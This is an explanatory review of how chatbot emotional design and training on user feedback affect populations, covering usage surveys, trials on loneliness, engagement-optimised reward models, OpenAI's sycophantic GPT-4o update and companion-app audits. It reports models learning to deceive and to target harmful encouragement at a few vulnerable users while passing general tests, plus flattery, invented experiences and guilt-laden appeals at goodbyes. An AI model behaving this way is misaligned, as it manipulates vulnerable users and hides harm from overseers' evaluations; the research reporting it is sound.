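# Persuasion and emotional design in chatbots: effects on whole populations

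## Who talks to chatbots, and what a population effect is

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. A company then trains the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. The company can make the same model brisk or affectionate, quick to agree or ready to argue, and its choice reaches all its users at once.

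Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study whether such choices make chatbot users lonelier, change their opinions, affect what they buy or, in rare cases, lead to severe distress. An influence too slight for any one user to notice can still matter if it reaches enough people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

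### Companion apps and general-purpose assistants

Some companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or role-play, and people who use them expect some kind of relationship. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants, meant for any task. Early research on emotional attachment to chatbots concentrated on companion apps, but most affective use, meaning use for emotional support, companionship or personal disclosure, seems to happen in general-purpose assistants.

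*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that much emotional use of chatbots begins by accident. Someone asking for help with a tense email may vent about the colleague who will receive it, and someone preparing questions for a doctor may reveal how frightened she is. The chatbot responds to the feeling as well as the request, the user finds this pleasant, and the next disclosure comes more easily. Shi and colleagues compare this to friendships at work, which also start with a task. They add that people confide in chatbots because one is available at two in the morning, when friends are asleep, and because doing so carries less risk of embarrassment or of being a burden.

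Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study of conversations with the company's own assistant, provides some direct evidence of this drift. In longer exchanges, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship, which was not what the user had come for.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a month-long trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used AI built for companionship, against 68% for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Because 68% is larger than the 33% who reported any emotional use, it must be either a share of that 33% or a the share of adults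 who used general-purpose AI for any purpose. On either reading, general-purpose assistants reach far more people than companion apps do. The 33% may be an overestimate, because these adults had agreed to spend a month talking to an AI, and people who avoid the technology may have declined.

The numbers are at least as high among young people. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The last figure matches the earlier 33% only by coincidence, since Gallup asked a different question of a different age group. In most countries, young people most often rated their AI companionship as middling, and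 the share who called it high quality ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia. Younger children use chatbots too. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes American research in which most said they turned to chatbots for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious.

### A third of people, a fiftieth of messages

In counts of what people actually type, however, personal and emotional uses make up a small share. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic and placed 1.9% of messages under relationships or personal reflection. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study. Anthropic's 2025 study began with about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classified 2.9% as affective, mostly requests for interpersonal advice and coaching. Companionship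 and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

These percentages are shares of messages, not people, so readers have been wrong to take them as proof that emotional use is limited to a few people.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. In mid-2025, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, 100 users send about 2,600 messages a week, of which 1.9%, or 49, are personal. One very attached user could have written all 49, or 49 users could have written one each. If 8 of the 100 confide in the chatbot every week, as in the British survey, they could account for all 49 by sending about six each, which is one short conversation. Over a year, the 100 users send around 2,500 personal messages, enough for 33 of them to send 75 each. The calculation mixes British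 adults with ChatGPT's users worldwide, so it shows only that both sets of figures can be right, not how many people confide.

The same thing happens with conversations. Suppose each one has a fixed and independent chance *p* of being affective. Then the chance that a user has at least one affective conversation among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2.9%, that chance reaches about a third after fourteen conversations. In practice, some users never confide in a chatbot and others do so daily, so the share of users who have had an affective conversation is lower than the formula gives. On the other hand, people tend to try more things the longer they stay. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried and were sending 50% more messages a day.

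One study measured both the share of conversations that are social and the share of people who have them, which is better evidence than the arithmetic above. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations they collected, but only 20.2% of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes, so roughly four in five had.

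Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports at most 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category, and the company concludes that a few heavy users did not drive its results. This check is limited, because a random sample drawn over two weeks picks up only some of a heavy user's conversations. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic came closer to counting people by sampling a million conversations and filtering them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, someone was asking what to do in their own life. That category is wider than emotional support, because it includes questions about careers, health and money.

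The low percentages may also understate emotional use because they count messages by topic. A message that asks for help with an apology and also confesses guilt could easily be counted as "writing". If Shi and colleagues are right about how emotional use begins, topic counts will miss much of it.

### Emotional design, persuasion and manipulation

This section defines three terms needed to discuss influence. It illustrates all of them with a hypothetical user who has slept badly for a week and asks a chatbot what she should do.

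Emotional design covers any choice by a developer that affects how a chatbot makes users feel, whether or not the developer intended the effect. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have slept badly all week. One company's chatbot says that sounds exhausting, then gives advice about caffeine and bedtimes. Another company's chatbot gives only the same advice. Both companies have made an emotional design choice, including the one whose chatbot sounds cold.

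Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, chooses or does. Our user mentions that her mattress is fifteen years old and sags. The chatbot recommends a new one, explains how a sagging mattress can strain the back, and adds that the shop takes returns for 100 days. She can check these reasons and reject them. If a company trained or instructed the chatbot to sell mattresses, this is engineered persuasion, though the reasons may be good.

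Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, whereas honest persuasion gives them reasons. A chatbot selling mattresses would deceive a customer if it claimed that only one was left when the warehouse was full. It would exploit her fear if it brought up the marriage troubles she confided last month and suggested that her husband won't put up with many more bad nights.

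The hard cases lie between these. Suppose the company kept the sympathetic opening line because customers who read it bought more mattresses. The line is kind, and true as far as it goes, but it isn't a reason to buy anything. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether you think a tired person's liking for a sympathetic voice is a weakness that the company exploits, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about that. Researchers can, however, measure whether the line changes what people feel and do.

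### How researchers measure an effect

The best tool for this is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. To study how everyday use of AI assistants affects people's social lives, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 participants to go without the assistants for two weeks, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce the break. The other 319 participants gave up AI for a single day. They were the control group, used to estimate what would have happened anyway. Loneliness can fall in both groups over a fortnight because the weather improves, or because answering surveys about friendship reminds people to phone their friends. Since participants were sorted by chance, the groups should also contain similar numbers of shy people, heavy users and recent divorcees. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the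 treatment.

Zhao and colleagues had even the control group give up AI so that both groups would feel they were taking part in an abstinence study. They wanted participants in the two-week group to be less inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers hoped for. They also wanted similar numbers to drop out of each group, because uneven losses can make randomised groups less comparable.

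Studies measure loneliness, mood or attachment on different scales, and a drop of two points is hard to interpret without knowing how widely people's scores vary. Researchers therefore often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of that spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD relative to the control group. If 100 people were lined up from least to most lonely, a change of that size would move the person in the middle about four places, and hardly anyone would notice it in themselves.

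Any result also depends partly on chance, since a different sample of participants would have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows how much this matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users rated some versions of a chatbot 7.40 points more engaging than others on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.35 to 9.45. If the researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. For helpfulness, the difference was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29, which includes zero. This doesn't prove that the versions were equally helpful, but it makes a gap of more than two or three points unlikely.

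An estimate with a narrow interval can still mislead if the study asked a badly chosen question or recruited an unusual group of volunteers. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' participants had all said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excluded anyone who wouldn't.

### The effect of design and the effect of use

The two trials answer different questions, and a lot of public argument about chatbots runs them together.

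Everyone in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot, but the chatbots varied in relationship-seeking, meaning how much they acted like a friend by expressing feelings, claiming experiences and showing personal interest. Comparing the versions shows an effect of design, which is the difference between using a chatbot built one way and using one built another way. Zhao and colleagues varied whether people used chatbots and left the chatbots unchanged. They measured an effect of use, which is the difference between using a chatbot and not using one.

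Measuring the effect of a chatbot's design doesn't tell us the effect of using one, or vice versa. If every version of an assistant takes up the same half hour that people would otherwise have spent with friends, using it could make them much lonelier, while making it warmer or colder would change nothing. If a flattering version does harm and a blunt one does good, design has a large effect, but a trial of use that pooled the two versions might find none. A regulator considering restrictions on simulated affection needs evidence about design, while a parent deciding whether to allow chatbots at home needs evidence about use.

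Design might also affect how much people use a chatbot, since they may return more often to a warmer one. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk for five to ten minutes every weekday whichever version they had, so their trial provides little evidence about whether warmth increases use.

Most of the headlines come from comparing people who choose to use chatbots heavily, or for company, with people who don't. In the Gallup survey, those who used AI as a companion were lonelier. According to Gault, the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led young people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else caused both. A gap in loneliness between users and non-users can arise even if chatbots have no effect on it. If 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them try an AI companion along with a quarter of the rest, there will be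 100 lonely users and 200 others. One in three users will then be lonely, compared with one in seven non-users.

A population effect is the difference between how a whole population fares and how it would have fared under a stated alternative, such as a less flattering chatbot or no chatbot. It depends on how strongly the average person responds, how many people the chatbot reaches, and whether a few people respond far more than the rest. It also includes effects on people who never use the chatbot. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the written answers from the abstaining group mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues with things they would otherwise have taken to AI. The trial did not count the friends, family and colleagues who took part in those conversations.

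## How training and product tests shape a chatbot's emotional manner

Companies set a chatbot's manner in post-training, the stage after the model learns to predict text, and then test the result on some users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published to explain how an update had gone wrong, describes this process for ChatGPT.

### From users' reactions to a released model

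In post-training, the model first learns to imitate a large set of good responses written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

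A chatbot company records whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for a different answer, keep talking or leave. Training involves too many responses for users to rate each one, so the company can use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react to a response they haven't seen. It can then train the chatbot to give responses that the reward model predicts users will react to favorably.

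When a new version looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns its users to different versions. This raises a question about consent if nobody tells them. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the new version does well, the company releases it to everyone.

Developers rely on users' reactions both in training and in the A/B test, so the test is a poor check on the training. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings will make the chatbot more flattering, and the users in the test will like it.

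### A small change of weight

The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are a response's scores, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights that the company gives them, the total reward is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose someone asks whether her first novel is ready to send to agents. A candid answer tells her that the opening drags and suggests where to cut. A flattering one calls the book extraordinary and mentions the opening in passing. The company scores each answer from 0 to 1 for quality and for the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. These numbers are invented:

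| Answer | Quality | Chance of thumbs-up | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher with the first pair of weights, but the flattering one overtakes it once the thumbs-up weight passes one-third, as it does in the second pair. Training would then push the model towards flattering answers, probably on other subjects as well as novels, even though nobody at the company has decided that the chatbot should flatter novelists.

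A company can cross the line without deliberately lowering any weight. Adding a signal for users' approval makes quality a smaller share of the total, even if the quality signal stays the same.

### Chai trains for engagement

The companion-app company Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already shown that users' behaviour works well as a training signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments to make these chatbots more engaging without paying people to rate responses. The researchers instead took their labels from what users did. In the simplest version, a response counted as engaging if the user replied to it and as unengaging if the conversation ended there. In another, it counted as unengaging if the user pressed the button to regenerate it.

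These labels are crude, because the last response counts as a failure whether the user left out of boredom or because her train arrived. But much of this noise averages out over millions of conversations, and the company gets the labels for free.

The team trained reward models on the labels and left the chatbot unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four responses, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether users replied made conversations 51% longer than without one. The largest gain across the experiments was about 70%.

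Irvine and colleagues also ran a thirty-day A/B test on new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. They measured retention, here the share of users who were still chatting on the thirtieth day, under three reward models:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
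| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would have stayed anyway, a 30% rise means 13 stay. According to the paper's summary, conversations up to 70% longer led to 30% better retention, but the version with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The table suggests that lengthening conversations and bringing users back the next month are partly different goals. Selecting responses that users didn't reject barely lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention twice as much as selecting responses that kept them talking.

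Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the winning responses were warmer, more flattering or more dramatic than the losing ones, or whether the users who stayed were any happier. Their trial provides good evidence that a company can increase engagement this way, but almost no evidence about how doing so affects people.

### A simulation of vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn to do to get good ratings from users. They took small open models that their developers had already trained to be safe, and trained them further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. Others wanted to book a trip and disliked hearing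 that the booking had failed.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbots encouraged the drug use and lied about the bookings. The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from background information about each user. It gave them harmful answers and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

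A hypothetical example shows how user ratings can reward a chatbot for encouraging harm only among vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9, while the other 98%, who are independent, rate them 0.8 and 0.1. A chatbot that always gives good advice averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and one that always encourages harm averages 0.116. One that gives each group what it prefers scores highest, at 0.802. Its gain over always giving good advice is tiny, but nothing in the reward counteracts it. A company comparing average ratings in an A/B test would see a slight improvement.

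Williams and colleagues point out that feedback from paid raters carries less of this risk, because a model usually has no information about the rater and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

Mixing in standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it made the models score better on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to notice. General tests for sycophancy (affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it) showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users.

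All the users in the study were simulated. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people would reward a chatbot for harming them, and they gave the vulnerable users recognisable traits. They also trained until the ratings stopped rising, with user feedback as the only reward, whereas commercial developers balance many signals. The study shows that targeting can arise without anyone intending it and that averages can hide it, but a simulation can't show how often this happens in products.

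### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product came six months later. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The company began rolling out another on 24 April 2025, and it reached all users the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI wrote that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

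The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the same shift as in the novel example, but in a product with 500 million weekly users. The company also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, and its engineers could see the training data. But it has not published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that signal caused.

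Before release, the model generally scored well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to keep conversations going and excessive in its validation. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion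 never became a formal objection, but the channel would still show that people at the company had noticed the problem.

OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users, despite its testers' unease, and later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

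The public hated a model that test users had liked. Part of the reason may be that most users never minded it, since people who complain online aren't a random sample. Time is another likely reason, because compliments that please at first may become irritating when repeated. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

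Kirk and colleagues found something similar with warmth in a month-long trial. In the first conversation, participants rated chatbots that acted like friends 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A short A/B test would have missed this decline. The trial used a different model and varied friendliness rather than flattery, so it supports OpenAI's explanation only indirectly.

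The rollback restored a version from late March that was still somewhat flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go further back because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing users before and after the rollback therefore means comparing people who used a very flattering chatbot with people who used a somewhat flattering one.

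### Why companies want users to return

Well before the April update, OpenAI had begun to treat return visits as a measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace this to early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had the company hire an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues saw no reason to care, since the company had until then judged itself by how impressive its research demonstrations were. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week was an important measure. Four employees said that users of the ill-fated April version were more likely to come back daily.

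OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People do return to useful things, such as a good dictionary, but they also return to slot machines, so a return rate alone doesn't show that a product is useful.

Retention matters to a subscription business because each extra month brings in another payment. If a chatbot costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays ten months and pays $200. If a friendlier manner cuts cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber stays twelve and a half months and pays $250. But the company gains nothing directly from longer conversations and has to pay for the computing behind every message, so its ideal customer stays subscribed for years and sends few messages.

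Advertising changes the calculation. If a company shows an advertisement every ten messages, a user who sends 40 messages a week is worth a third more than one who sends 30. It then has a reason to lengthen conversations as well as to bring people back. Chai's results suggest that the two aims would favour different training. Judging by its A/B test, a business that lives on subscriptions would do better by avoiding responses that users reject, and one that lives on advertising would put more weight on keeping them talking. (The same methods could also train a chatbot to sell things to its users or change their opinions.)

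Free users matter too, because some will pay later and their numbers impress investors. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a less validating model, Turley told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction.

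Companies also face pressure to limit flattery. It annoys people who need correct answers for their work, and OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because of how it behaved. The company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits when the Times published its investigation. The incentives to make a chatbot warmer therefore don't determine what a company will do, but they make it likely that its staff will have data showing that the warmer version did better.

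### Chatbots became friendlier from 2023 to 2025

Newer models act more like friends than older ones, as we would expect if commercial pressure and training on users' preferences were shaping models across the industry. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each response from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

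The measurement has some weaknesses. A language model did the scoring, and it might have given higher scores for features of newer writing that people wouldn't call friendly. The researchers used prompts they had written to bring out this behaviour, so the scores don't describe an average conversation. They also counted every model equally, however few people used it. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to have produced a rise this large. But the trend doesn't show why companies' models changed, since either training on feedback or many separate decisions to make a chatbot pleasant would produce it.

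### Intended effects and side effects

Over several years, OpenAI's tone team deliberately turned what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. The sycophancy of April 2025 was a side effect of changes the company had made for other reasons, and OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid sycophancy in its own rules for them.

When Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. They had trained the adjustment on examples of friendliness, not agreement. A company that trains a chatbot only to be warmer may therefore also make it more agreeable, unless it trains against agreeableness.

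A company has to notice a side effect before it can undo it, whereas undoing an intended effect requires the company to change its mind. Once a company knows about a side effect, though, it can no longer treat it as an accident. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI also kept the March version for its skill at mathematics, knowing that it flattered people, and so chose to accept the flattery for a while.

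### What companies now test before release

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

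Companies publish many of their results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance, which checks for responses that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI added this test to its standard checks for future models. According to the *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the early version used difficult material, typically very long conversations in which an older model had behaved badly.

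By July 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to what the chatbot says and try to draw it into breaking the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of messages that complied with its policy on emotional reliance. The share was 85.7% for GPT-5.1, 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 98.5% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and rose to 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its generation. GPT-5.5 broke the policy more than five times as often as GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol about three times as often. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, so the failure rates are far higher than users would meet in ordinary conversations, but the results still show that a newer model isn't always better. The card's table of contents has no heading for sycophancy.

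OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The company also trained it not to take part in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for this age group.

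Anthropic reports that sycophancy in its models fell and then levelled off. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, according to *Protecting well being of users*. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of user wellbeing. *Claude Fable 5* reports similar results for Claude Fable 5, except for some worse responses about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely dealt with by changing the system prompt.

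In all these tests, the company grades its own chatbot, often using a language model. A test of rule-breaking also misses changes that the rules allow, so a chatbot could become much warmer and keep the same score. And if Williams and colleagues are right, a model that misbehaves only with a few vulnerable users could easily pass a general test.

Hands-on testing can find problems that automated tests miss. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on Anthropic's automated sycophancy test as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", meaning that it tended to give in when a user objected.

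## What chatbots say to keep people talking

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can lead it to tell people it missed them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) includes many such messages. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. Six of the 16 had fallen for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The researchers recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't be used to estimate how often chatbots say these things.

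To count how often chatbots try to keep people talking, researchers need written rules and a way to apply them to transcripts. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with advice from psychologists, then used a language model to check replies against nine of its rules.

### Feelings, experiences and confidences

A lonely traveller sent her companion chatbot a photo of the place she was visiting. It recommended a real restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the chatbot's trip was fictional but told Chen and Hiniker that it stopped her feeling lonely. Another user, whose family didn't understand his autism, had a companion that claimed to be autistic and to have had the same trouble at home.

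These claims work because people apply social rules to machines that talk, even when they know the machines aren't people. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) traces this finding to experiments from the 1990s, long before chatbots worked well. If something claims to be worried, we tend to ask what's wrong. When one student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked why it was concerned.

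Invented personal details are easy to find in a transcript because a chatbot's claim to have colleagues or to have eaten lunch must be false. Huang and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on such details and 92.5% on claimed emotions.

Such stories are also self-disclosure, which means telling someone personal things about oneself. When one person confides in another, the other tends to confide something of similar depth, and they come to like each other more. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) graded the depth of users' disclosures on four levels, from plain facts to emotional vulnerability. Grading the chatbot's disclosures on the same scale would show whether they come before deeper ones from the user.

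Kwok and colleagues studied influence in the other direction, from users' confiding to chatbots' replies. In their tests, simulated users sent equally personal messages after different conversations. Models responded differently depending on how much the user had already confided, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Most of the differences shrank but remained detectable after four turns of shallow talk. On several behaviours, models differed most consistently from human supporters when users pulled back from confiding, rather than when they opened up. A test of a single message and reply would not detect these patterns.

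### Flattery

One woman told her companion chatbot that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was very smart. She came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. Another woman told a chatbot about her quarrels with her boyfriend because it would say she was right.

Psychologists have long linked praise and agreement to being liked. Huang and colleagues check separately for unsolicited compliments and for agreement with wrong or questionable claims. Models that did more of one tended to do more of the other, but the correlation was only moderate (0.58), so a sycophancy test that covers only agreement can miss a model that gives excessive compliments.

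Flattery is harder to measure than a chatbot's false claim to have eaten lunch, because whether praise is flattery depends on whether the user deserves it. Pairs of human annotators agreed on flattery 90% of the time, but the automated judge matched their labels only 70% of the time.

### Memory and unprompted messages

One user felt that her companion chatbot cared about her when it brought up a small detail from days earlier. That would be a fair inference about a person, because people forget what doesn't matter to them, but software can store every detail whether it matters or not.

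To measure a chatbot's memory from transcripts, a researcher needs the earlier conversations as well as the current one, and has to check that what the chatbot recalls is right. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for this check. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a month-long trial of a companion chatbot in which the step that should have merged new material with old never ran in two layers of its memory. The chatbot still spoke fluently, and participants rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale.

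Some companion chatbots also message users first. When one woman visited her boyfriend in another city, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with a person and not with it. An unexpected message usually means somebody was thinking of us, and ignoring it feels rude. Researchers with time-stamped logs could measure how often the chatbot starts a conversation and how long it waits after the user falls silent. Huang and colleagues left notifications out of their benchmark because they can't be detected from a single reply.

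Follow-up questions within a conversation also invite the user to keep talking. A man who had been feeling down told his companion chatbot that its words had helped, which might have been a natural place to stop. The chatbot then asked him whether he felt a soft warmth or just relief.

### Appeals at the goodbye

Chen and Hiniker report that one companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. Milder appeals have been the subject of the most thorough study of any of these features, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In it, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first asked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since they could simply close the app. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "ttyl":

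| Source of conversations | Conversations | Share with a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, an early chatbot | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, a wellness app | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| An earlier experiment with a companion built on GPT-4 | 2,198 | 11.8% |

People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and in some groups of very long conversations, more than half of people did. A company whose software recognises goodbyes therefore knows when a user is about to leave, and that user is often a keen one.

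The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with each chatbot and send a goodbye from a fixed list. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand. In the paper's summary, they call these "1,200 real farewells", although no real users were saying goodbye. The audit shows that these real products produce such appeals, but it can't show how often users see them, because people choose their own characters and may talk for hours.

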